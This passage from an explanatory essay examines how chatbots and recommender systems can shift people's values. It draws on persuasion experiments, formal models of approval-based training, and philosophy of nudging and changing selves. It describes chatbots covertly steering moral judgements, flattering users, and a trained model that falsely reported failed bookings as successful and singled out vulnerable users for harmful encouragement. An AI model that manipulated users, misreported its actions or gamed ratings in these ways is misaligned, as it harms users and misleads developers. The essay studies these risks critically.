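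Ten participants never spoke up about the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. They may have missed more of them, or the faces may have been harder to remember.

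Grassi and colleagues did not test political opinions, and they acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use magic tricks. People also remember a swap more easily after being told that swaps took place. Still, a participant who says nothing may be polite, confused or indifferent, none of which is approval. Politeness less easily explains why people in Lund still gave different answers on a new questionnaire a week later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such lasting shifts may come from people knowingly changing their minds and then forgetting their original choice.

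### Five minutes with a chatbot

Choice blindness relies on deceiving people about what they said, but a chatbot can change their answers just by talking to them. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. They rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who has performed poorly. After rating each act, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

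In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing this aim. If the participant had rated the act above 5, it pushed for leniency, and if below 5, for strictness. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, which served as the control condition, a chatbot discussed something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later. Their average ratings were:

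| Condition | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe these effects as large. They use Cohen's *d*, which divides the average change by a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. For leniency they report 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness they report 1.58 and 2.27, though their abstract gives the highest value as 2.07. The strictness figures seem too high. Ratings in that condition rose by 1.48 points over the two weeks, and dividing this by even the smallest standard deviation reported there gives only about 1.7.

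The ratings are more reliable. The chatbot moved people by more than a point towards strictness and by half to two-thirds of a point towards leniency. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the last two sets of ratings did not differ significantly in either direction.

The design makes the lasting effect harder to judge than the immediate one. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time even if nothing has happened, and people who give an unusually low one tend to give a higher one. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they were likely to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues found no such drift in the control condition over the five minutes, but by two weeks, control ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen significantly. Some of the lasting change might therefore have happened without any persuasion.

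The control conversations were also about unrelated subjects. People might change their ratings just from thinking about a nepotistic manager for five minutes, without any persuasion. A control chatbot that discussed the same act without trying to change the rating would better show how much of the change came from persuasion.

It is also debatable whether anyone's values changed. Participants rated the same eight acts each time, and nobody tested whether they had become stricter or more lenient about new acts. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed little and inconsistently.

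Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it. Teng and colleagues do not report asking participants directly whether they had noticed an attempt to change their minds, telling them about it afterwards, or asking whether they approved.

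It's hard to guess what the participants would have said. The chatbot was instructed to use questions and comparisons to raise considerations such as foreseeable harm or the pressure someone was under, without judging the participant. One person might say that it had simply made her think, while another might be annoyed to learn that it would have argued the opposite if she had started with a different rating.

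Warning people beforehand that an AI is biased may not stop it from shifting their attitudes. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning.

### What users rate, and what they regret

Outside the laboratory, people rate chatbots with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the exchanges more likely to distort users' judgement tended to get better ratings. In some of these, the chatbot's emphatic flattery confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them or that they were extraordinary. In others, the chatbot gave firm moral verdicts on people who weren't there, or wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

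Severe cases were rare overall but considerably more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. The problem also grew more common over the period Sharma and colleagues studied.

The higher ratings were for conversations with the potential to distort users' judgement, and flattery was only one of the patterns in them. Flattery would understandably be popular, because a man who suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him will probably prefer a chatbot that praises his insight to one that asks for evidence. But such users may also have come to the chatbot more upset than most, and been more grateful for any reply.

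To isolate the effect of flattery, researchers could randomly assign users with similar problems to a flattering or a candid version of the same chatbot. They could ask for a rating at the end of the conversation and another a month later, when a user who was thinking of confronting his colleagues, for example, has either done so or decided not to. If users of the flattering version give higher ratings than the other group at first but lower ratings a month later, the first rating is a poor measure of what people endorse. If they give higher ratings both times, they may be better off with that version, or it may have changed the standards by which they judge it.

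Sharma and colleagues' data can't settle this because they don't show how many users who gave a thumbs-up later regretted it. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings will usually have only users' initial ratings, not their later views.

### A study that would measure both tests

None of these studies measured either the prior-self test or the later-self test, because none of them systematically asked people whether they approved of a change in their values. To measure both, researchers would have to ask about approval before the influence, just after it, after telling people about it, and after a delay. The existing studies supply parts of this:

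| Study | Before | Just after | After disclosure | After a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strandberg and colleagues | Opinions only | Whether people accepted the false answers as theirs | No verdict reported | Opinions after a week |
| Hall and colleagues | Opinions and voting intention | Whether people accepted the false total, and voting intention | Some remarks, no count | Nothing |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral ratings only | Moral ratings, and how likeable and convincing the chatbot was | Nothing reported | Moral ratings after two weeks |
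| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Nothing | Regrets from some users |

Researchers studying involuntary psychiatric treatment later ask patients what they think of it, but they rarely have a record of what the patients thought before they became ill.

A better study could keep Teng and colleagues' conversations and add four questions:

1. **Before:** Would the participant approve of becoming more lenient about favouritism at work, and of a chatbot bringing this about without telling her? The researchers could hide this among questions about other possible changes, so that she can't guess which one they have in mind.
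2. **Just after:** The researchers show her both of her ratings, since she may not remember the first one. Does she approve of her new judgement, and of the conversation that led to it?
3. **After disclosure:** The researchers tell her that the chatbot was trying to change her mind and that they had picked the direction at random. Does she still approve of the judgement and of the method?
4. **After a delay:** What does she think of both after several weeks without talking to the chatbot?

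Participants should be able to answer that they approve, don't mind or object. They should also answer before they give any reasons, in case defending the new view strengthens it.

The first question could make people wary and change how they respond to the chatbot. To check this, the researchers could ask it of only a random half of the participants and see whether the other half change more. They should also vary when they disclose the influence. If everyone learns about it on the first day, nobody can tell whether a later loss of approval comes from the disclosure or from the passage of time, which is the problem with the experiment in Singapore. Telling half the participants on the first day and the rest several weeks later would separate these effects.

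The direction in which the chatbot argues should also be random, rather than depend on the person's first rating. Equal approval in both directions would give no reason to prefer either view. If approval were much more common in one direction, that might be evidence that people can tell which view is better, but it might also mean that the chatbot had better arguments for one side. A comparison group could discuss the same acts with a chatbot that isn't set up to persuade them. The researchers could then ask these people whether they wish someone had changed their minds, which is the kind of regret that matters under Howard's principle.

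Such a study would have to be much larger than Teng and colleagues'. Suppose 60% of participants approve when they don't know about the influence and 45% approve when they do. Researchers would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

It is also ethically difficult to study the most informative participants, those who reject the change beforehand and may approve of it afterwards, because influencing them means overriding their refusal. The researchers could instead ask for general permission to try to change some of the participant's opinions, without saying which, but this would exclude anyone who objects to all hidden influence. An ethics committee would probably also insist on small changes that the researchers can try to undo, such as a one-point shift on a scale of attitudes to nepotism.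 The results might then be weak evidence about someone who has spent three years with a companion app and no longer misses his friends.

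## What an AI does when it is trained to pass each test

Researchers can't easily change a real person's values after she has refused, just to find out whether she later approves, but they can do this to an imaginary person in a formal model, as Carroll and colleagues did. The model also lets them study how an AI would treat someone if its developers trained it to maximise that person's approval, given either before or after the change.

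Training an AI to maximise approval is more dangerous than using approval as a test. A test rules out some influences and doesn't rank the rest, whereas training pushes the AI towards whatever scores highest. If the developers overlooked an easy way to get approval, the AI may well learn to use it.

### A model in which values can change

AI researchers usually describe a system's choices as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves into a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the *horizon*.

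Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, meaning everything about them that affects how they would score an action. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times.

In symbols, θ is the cognitive state and r(θ, a) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a. (In the full model the score also depends on the state of the outside world.) The person starts in θ₀, is in θ₁ after the first action, and so on. Someone still has to decide which θ does the scoring. For three actions, the main options are:

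| Scoring rule | Total for actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ |
|---|---|
| First values | r(θ₀, a₁) + r(θ₀, a₂) + r(θ₀, a₃) |
| Last values | r(θ₃, a₁) + r(θ₃, a₂) + r(θ₃, a₃) |
| Current values | r(θ₀, a₁) + r(θ₁, a₂) + r(θ₂, a₃) |

Scoring by the person's first values is closest to the prior-self test, and scoring by their last values is closest to the later-self test. Scoring by current values, which matches neither test, judges each action by the values the person holds when the AI takes it. This seems reasonable because the person with those values has to live through the action.

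These scores match the tests only loosely because they apply to actions and their results, not to changes of values. A person in the model can object to being changed only by giving a low score to the action that changes him.

### Bob, step by step

At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. The scores are:

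| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob's scores also cover times when he would be the other Bob. Natural Bob doesn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories even if he has come to believe them, and influenced Bob wants to see them even if he has stopped believing them.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. If the AI always leaves him alone, he never changes, so all three rules give the same total. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the total depends on the rule:

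| Steps | Leave him alone | Influence him: first values | Influence him: last values | Influence him: current values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Mixing the two actions never does better than the better of these two policies. Under first values, the AI should leave Bob alone no matter how long the horizon is.

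Under last values, the AI scores higher by influencing Bob, even if it has only one step. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, looks back at what the AI did, and gives it 100. If it had left him alone, he would have given it 10. His original objection isn't counted in the total, so the AI can gain from overriding it without planning ahead.

Under current values, the objection counts only once, so the first act of influence scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, influencing Bob scores 100H − 200 and leaving him alone scores 10H. Influencing him therefore scores higher over three or more steps.

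If natural Bob hates the idea of being influenced, he could try to prevent it by giving it a much lower score. He would have to score the first act of influence below −800 for a horizon of ten steps, and even lower for a longer horizon. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to make the influence worthwhile again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that neither Bob would ever have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

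Scoring by current values adds up points from different selves as if they used the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person's first self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. His second self gives 25 and 20. Both prefer to be left alone. Yet over two steps, leaving him alone earns only 10 points, while influencing him first and then leaving him alone earns 25. The AI therefore scores higher by changing him against the wishes of both selves, because the second self gives more points for either action.

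Carroll and colleagues would rather respect the person's autonomy, since his selves agree about what they want, though one could argue that the AI has done him a favour because his second self is happier. Respecting his autonomy seems right if the numbers are only his answers to a question about his preferences, but this is less obvious if they measure how well his life is going.

### Longer and shorter horizons

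Bob's case might suggest that an AI scored by current values is safe if it never plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues partly support this with a proof for a simplified setting, in which a person has two possible selves and cannot return to the first. If the changed self gives a higher average score in the long run, influencing the person becomes optimal once the AI plans far enough ahead, however much the change lowers the score at first.

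But a short horizon can also encourage influence, because it leaves out later harms. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less afterwards. A system that optimizes only one step ahead should use the headline, while one with a longer horizon should avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They add that lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could let a system learn to make people addicted, which takes longer but may earn more reward.

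### What goes wrong with first values

Scoring by first values protects Bob only because he starts out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his values, the best policy under this scoring is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Suppose he then loses interest by chance and asks the AI to stop. Doing nothing now scores −100 by his first values, and drawing him back in scores 100, so the best policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

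Asking Bob again every month might not help, because he is likely to keep saying he wants to see more as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

Lock-in can also happen in less dramatic cases than a conspiracy theory. In another example, Charlie endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot, and the chatbot learns what he wants at that point. A chatbot trained to satisfy those initial wishes over many conversations would probably encourage the unhealthy thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question it.

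An AI could also stop someone from discovering a new interest. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooperative cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task he does. At first he cares only about delivering soups. If he puts an onion in a pot, he will begin to like handling onions and will then deliver fewer soups. An AI partner scored by his first values should block his way to the pot. A partner scored by his current or last values might instead block the plates until he gives up on soups, because each soup needs three onions and a player who likes onions can collect more points.

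Derek's case shows that scoring an AI by a person's first values doesn't always lead it to leave him as he is. Derek wants to be a poet but won't pursue it unless the AI motivates him, and he dislikes the life once he has it. If the AI is scored by his first values, its best policy is to make him a poet and never stop encouraging him, even though he then loses 10 points at every step by his current values. In the model, making this loss larger by any amount doesn't change the best policy. Scoring by the no-AI baseline doesn't help either, because without the AI Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

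A defender of the prior-self test could object that Derek approved of becoming a poet but not of coming to hate it. The model can't easily represent that distinction because its reward functions don't directly evaluate a move from one set of values to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. Still, Derek accepts from the beginning that poetry may make him unhappy, so he might approve even if he knew everything that would happen.

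Scoring by Derek's last values does no better for him. With more than one step, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him writing until just before the end and then let him stop. Once he is no longer a poet, he presumably recovers his old ambition and looks back on the poetry as what he always wanted. That final judgment leaves out how much he disliked writing it at the time. If the AI is scored by his current values, it leaves him alone, which spares him the misery, but he never writes anything.

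### The same numbers for Diana

Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so the totals in his table also apply to her. No scoring rule will therefore satisfy someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. The AI leaves both alone if it is scored by their first values, and influences both if it is scored by their last values or, from three steps onwards, by their current values. It also leaves both alone under more cautious rules, such as acting only where every possible self prefers the result to inaction, or never departing from the no-AI baseline.

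A developer who knew about both cases could write a separate rule for each, but a social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody can work through every case beforehand. Carroll and colleagues therefore expect developers to need a general rule, and any general rule based only on these numbers will treat Bob and Diana alike.

Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score a person's whole history, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a single, fixed reward function. That function could reward nudges and penalise conspiracy theories, but someone must first decide that the two should be treated differently.

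### Which rule do real systems follow?

Developers don't usually choose between these rules explicitly, but the way they collect feedback partly determines which one they use. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is scored roughly by current values, because people click on what they want at the moment. A system that learns a user's wishes once and then acts on them for months is closer to being scored by first values.

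Chatbots are harder to place. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare finished responses, and developers train the chatbot to produce the kind that people prefer. This resembles scoring by last values, because people choose after reading the responses, which may already have flattered or persuaded them. A thumbs-up for a whole conversation resembles it even more, since the user gives it after everything the chatbot has said.

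The resemblance is loose in several ways. The person comparing responses is often a paid annotator rather than the user, so the training would reward influencing the annotator. Carroll and colleagues also have to assume that each annotator reads every response in the same state of mind, unaffected by the ones she has just read. And developers combine ratings from many people at different times, so the resulting scores may not match the values any one person ever held.

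The choice of what counts as a step also matters. If each word or part of a word is a step, the annotator judges at the end of a long sequence, which looks like last values. If the whole response is one step, and we assume that reading it doesn't change her standards, the same training looks like current values with a horizon of one. In Bob's case, with one step, last values favour manipulating him, while current values favour leaving him alone. We therefore can't determine from the model alone whether training on ratings leads to manipulation.

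### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and nearly always behaved well. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it towards the replies these users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the process several times.

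They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy:** Users wanted encouragement for harmful habits. The model learned to give it.
- **Bookings:** The booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks.
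- **Politics:** The model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies. In a further therapy experiment, only 2% did. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A company that looked only at such a model's average ratings could find them excellent and have no reason to suspect a problem.

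Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made little difference in the therapy case, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking case, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models.

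Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified harmful replies by saying they were good for the user. Written reasoning may not show how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence of a paternalistic motive. It does show that a model can plausibly appeal to someone's welfare to justify behaviour that training selected for approval alone.

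The advice case is the most relevant to value change. If the chatbot persuaded a user to try the harmful thing, the simulation gave him a pleasant experience, and he rated the rest of the conversation more highly. As with Bob, influence at one step raised the score at the next. In the other cases, the model mostly gained approval by telling people what they wanted to hear or hiding a failure, without having to change what they cared about.

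Williams and colleagues admit that their advice case is unrealistic as it stands, but say a model might learn to pick out the few people who would enjoy the harmful thing at first, and encourage only them. The experiment had no real users, partly because involving them would have been unethical. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, the training was unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce models that exploit ratings, but it doesn't test the prediction that long horizons make it worthwhile for a model to change people.

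### Does training on ratings cause the flattery?

Later work has questioned how much of chatbots' ordinary flattery comes from training on people's ratings. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users and mirror their beliefs and values. The usual explanation is that people prefer agreeable answers and developers train on those preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes some of the evidence for this. An analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. A comparison of 11 chatbots found that they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

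*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes this explanation with evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in two earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and when it learns from example answers. Training on preferences may add to it, but plays a secondary role. Earlier findings about the first stage conflict. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, one group found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt with OpenAI's models did not reproduce it.

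If *Don't Blame The Preferences* is right, a chatbot's agreeableness alone doesn't show that its developers rewarded it for winning approval. Williams and colleagues can still attribute the increase in harm in their experiment with simulated users to training on ratings, because they measured their model before and after that training.

Sycophancy also looks more like lock-in than like what happens to Bob when an AI makes him a conspiracy theorist. A chatbot that takes the user's side in every moral conflict has little need to change her values, because it can already please her. In the model, too, changing someone is worthwhile only if the changed person's scores make up for the loss from changing them. Always agreeing with the user could still shape her values over time if it removed disagreements that would have made her reconsider them.

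Some developers have found ratings unreliable for more mundane reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, reports that predictions of users' thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, so the training would have favoured flattery. They also often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rated the final answer instead, which favoured long answers. The developers used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking possible responses.

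Others are more enthusiastic about learning from users. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that user feedback substantially improved an AI agent's product recommendations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on users' conversations and their comments on earlier replies, and found clear gains when it measured results for individual users. But a better match between a recommendation and what a shopper wants doesn't show whether the system has learned her wishes or helped to form them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system could gradually shift users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing only to serve them, which it calls "preference laundering", though it doesn't show that this has happened.

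*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* goes further and recommends a chatbot that keeps learning from its users after release. The people whose feedback trains the next version have then already spent months with the current one. The "first values" they bring to the next version are therefore partly the "last values" they had after using the current one, and any influence that the ratings rewarded in one round becomes part of the starting point for the next.

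Repeated retraining can also lengthen the horizon without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues show this for a recommender that picks only the next video but aims at a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, then under idealised conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. A company could therefore believe that its system looks one step ahead when it effectively looks far enough ahead to gain from changing Bob. A system trained on current values would leave him alone if it looked only one step ahead.

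## Requiring approval both before and after

An AI scored by a person's initial values can lock them into a mistake, while one scored by their final values can raise its score by changing those values so that the person approves. Because the two approvals fail in different ways, it makes sense to require both, as the two-time test does.

Requiring approval beforehand rules out self-validating manipulation, which is by definition influence that the person rejects beforehand. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories therefore fails the test, however much he enjoys them later. Requiring approval afterward rules out changes that the person wanted but later dislikes, such as Derek's becoming a poet.

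In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes a man whose change in values could easily win his approval both before and after. Giang values seriousness and regards joking with his friends as a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity slightly more. He feels sure that if he spends more time with his friend Gail, his values will gradually come to match hers. If an assistant encouraged him to see more of Gail, and he was glad of it a year later, few people would object.

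Before the change, the person's later approval can only be forecast. Under the later-self test, a forecast of approval is enough to override a refusal. The two-time test also requires the person to accept the change beforehand, so a forecast can only stop a change they have already accepted. If that forecast is too optimistic, people end up with changes they agreed to and regret, which seems a less serious wrong than forcing changes on them.

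### Better off, as judged by which self?

Much of the argument about requiring approval both before and after a change comes from the debate on nudges. Thaler and Sunstein's criterion, that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", does not specify when they judge. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge improves their welfare. He compares nudging to a satnav, which finds a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination. The comparison gives less guidance about an AI that changes what a person wants.

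Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who thought that the criterion either covered only people with problems of self-control or relied on their "latent preferences", meaning what they would prefer if they made no errors. Sunstein answers by sorting nudges into three kinds. Some help people do what they already want, some help them overcome a lack of self-control, and some form or change what they want. His examples fare differently under the two-time test:

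| Kind of nudge | Sunstein's example | Approves before? | Approves after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with an existing aim | Luke has heart disease and forgets his medication. His doctor texts him reminders. | Yes | Yes |
| Helps with self-control | Ted wants to stop smoking and can't. Graphic pictures on the packets make him quit. | Yes | Yes |
| Changes what the person wants | Jonathan likes making phone calls while driving. Vivid warnings stop him, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. | No | Yes |
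| Forms what the person wants | Mary is content with whichever health plan she gets by default, whether cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. | No view | Yes, either way |

Sugden doubted that many people would admit to a problem like Ted's. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue, while 22% disagreed. But his question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which may have encouraged agreement. People can also admit to eating too much without wanting anyone to nudge them to eat less.

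The change in Jonathan fails the two-time test, though it may save his life. Perhaps he has only learned how dangerous the calls are, in which case his values haven't changed and the test doesn't apply.

Mary is harder to classify because she had no view beforehand. If having no view counts as withholding approval, both defaults fail, yet the insurer has to give her one of the plans or make her choose. If it is enough that she would have approved, she could probably have approved of either. Sunstein admits that his criterion doesn't pick out one answer here, but says it still rules out a default that Mary would dislike. To choose between defaults that she would like, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose. He also concedes that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes because it changed the person's preferences,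 and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

### The answer depends on how one asks

Sugden thought the problem went deeper. Another of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content with either choice.

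Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden's reply. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before surgery, reads a website that presents the same facts the other way round. He may now wish he had declined. His judgement still varies with what he is attending to, so the doctor didn't give him a settled new preference. Sugden concludes that Thomas's judgement can't determine the context in which he should choose, because his judgement depends on that context.

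If Sugden is right, a person may give a different verdict for every way of putting the question, so the two-time test has no single earlier verdict to compare with a single later one. A user might say yes if an assistant asks whether she would like to be less dependent on other people's opinions, but no if it describes the same change as caring less about what her friends think of her. Whoever chooses the wording can therefore influence her answers both before and after the change.

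One could require that the person approve of the change under every fair description of it. This would not help Thomas, who must either have the operation or go without it, because he would reject the operation under one description and reject going without it under the other. The requirement is more workable for changes of value, where an assistant that gets mixed answers can usually leave the person's values as they are.

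The developers also cannot easily rely on what she would say if she were free of bias. Sugden argues that the idea that people have stable preferences underneath their errors has no basis in psychology. The way options are presented can still affect people who have all the facts and no particular bias, as when a busy diner takes the first dish she sees.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) also turn to measures of welfare for transformative experiences, where the criterion again doesn't pick out one answer. That remedy works better for Mary than for a prospective parent. Mary's plans differ mainly in what she pays and which treatments they cover, and she cares about money and health under both. But parenthood may change how much a person cares about nearly everything one might measure.

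### A change that passes and still seems wrong

In the blog post *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child when he would rather stay childless. Afterwards he loves the child and, even with full information and time to reflect, would approve of the nudge. He might approve even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail. Pettigrew thinks those methods would go too far, and considers requiring approval both before and after. The nudge would fail that test because he didn't want to adopt beforehand.

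But he has a counterexample to the two-time test as well, and credits the philosopher Krister Bykvist with another version of it. He describes it in words, and the numbers here are only an illustration. A woman rates two possible lives, and her ratings will change if she becomes a parent:

| Her values | Life as a parent | Life without children |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 80 | 75 |
| Later, if she becomes a parent | 30 | 20 |
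| Later, if she stays childless | 80 | 75 |

She prefers parenthood now, by 80 to 75. If she becomes a parent, she will still prefer it, by 30 to 20. She approves of the nudge both before and after, so it meets the requirement. Yet it takes her from a life she would have valued at 75 to one she values at only 30.

The two-time test misses this because it compares the two lives by one set of values at a time. It doesn't compare what she thinks of parenthood as a parent with what she would have thought of childlessness as a childless woman. Howard's principle, which depends on whether the person would have regretted being left alone, also misses this, because if she had stayed childless, she would always have slightly wished for a child.

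The example is open to doubt because it assumes that a score of 30 under one set of values means less than a score of 75 under another. Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values a life by finding a gamble that she considers equally good. Suppose the best life she can imagine scores 100 and the worst scores 0. If she is indifferent between being a parent and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, being a parent scores 80.

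This method gives the numbers within each row, but the ends of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 60 to both numbers in the middle row would not change any of her preferences as a parent. Her life as a parent would then score 90 rather than 30, and the nudge would seem to have done her good. So the counterexample needs a further reason to believe she really would value her life less. Pettigrew accepts that such comparisons need a defence, and devotes a chapter to them.

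A lower score might also mean that her standards have risen. Pettigrew's character Cheragh has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. If she writes it, she will acquire higher standards, find that the book doesn't meet them, and wish she had never bothered. Her poor opinion of the book doesn't show that writing it made her life worse, since she may have become a better critic. But it is hard to explain every low score this way. When someone becomes a parent and then finds little in life worth having, higher standards are not the whole explanation.

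### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as something like a corporation made up of past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive and decides for them all. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* explains that, for Pettigrew, future selves count because the decision affects them, and past selves may count because their sacrifices put the present self where it is.

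On this account, the present self supplies the beliefs about what is likely to happen, and all the selves contribute to the values. The value of an option *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here *s* is a possible outcome, and P is the probability the present self assigns to it if she chooses *a*. Each U is how much one of her selves in that outcome values it, and each α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and she should choose the option with the highest total.

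Applied to the illustration, this brings in the comparison that was missing. Suppose, for simplicity, that she has only a present self and one later self, whose weight is *w*:

- **Parenthood:** 80(1 − w) + 30w = 80 − 50w
- **Childlessness:** 75(1 − w) + 75w = 75

Parenthood scores higher only if *w* is below 0.1. If the later self counts for more than a tenth of the total, she should stay childless, although she prefers parenthood now and would prefer it afterwards.

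The result changes if there is only a 20% chance that parenthood will change her values in this way, and otherwise they stay as they are. Her later self will then value parenthood at 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70 on average. Parenthood therefore scores 80 − 10*w*, and is the better choice as long as *w* is below a half.

The verdict depends heavily on the weights, and there is no formula for setting them. Pettigrew suggests that they should reflect how closely the present self is connected to each of the others. He considers three connections: whether one self has benefited from another's sacrifices, whether they share memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, and whether they share values. He expects there are others. One connection can be strong while another is weak. As a parent, the woman will remember her childless years well but share few of the values she had then. Two sensible people could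 easily disagree about whether the parent deserves 5% of the weight or 30%, and in this example they would give opposite advice.

His theory concerns what a person should choose for herself, rather than what others may do to her. An AI that used it to justify influencing people would protect them less than one that used the two-time test. Natural Bob scores one act of influence at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at 100. If the later Bob's score has weight *w* and the earlier Bob's has weight 1 − *w*, the influence is worth 200*w* − 100, which is more than the 10 for leaving him alone whenever *w* exceeds 0.55.

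One could give influenced Bob's opinion less weight because he has little in common with natural Bob. But this reasoning would also discount the opinion of the man who has stopped despising his foreign neighbours, since his values have changed too. If an AI's developers set the weights, they could favour whichever self approves of their product.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter condition that needs neither weights nor a common scale. In their formal model, an AI's policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every set of values that the person might come to hold rates it at least as high as the AI doing nothing. In symbols,

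EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where π is the AI's policy, π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing, and EU_θ is the total score that values θ are expected to give over the whole period. A set of values is *reachable* if the person would have some chance of acquiring it under at least one policy. So the condition requires approval from more than two selves, including some who may never exist.

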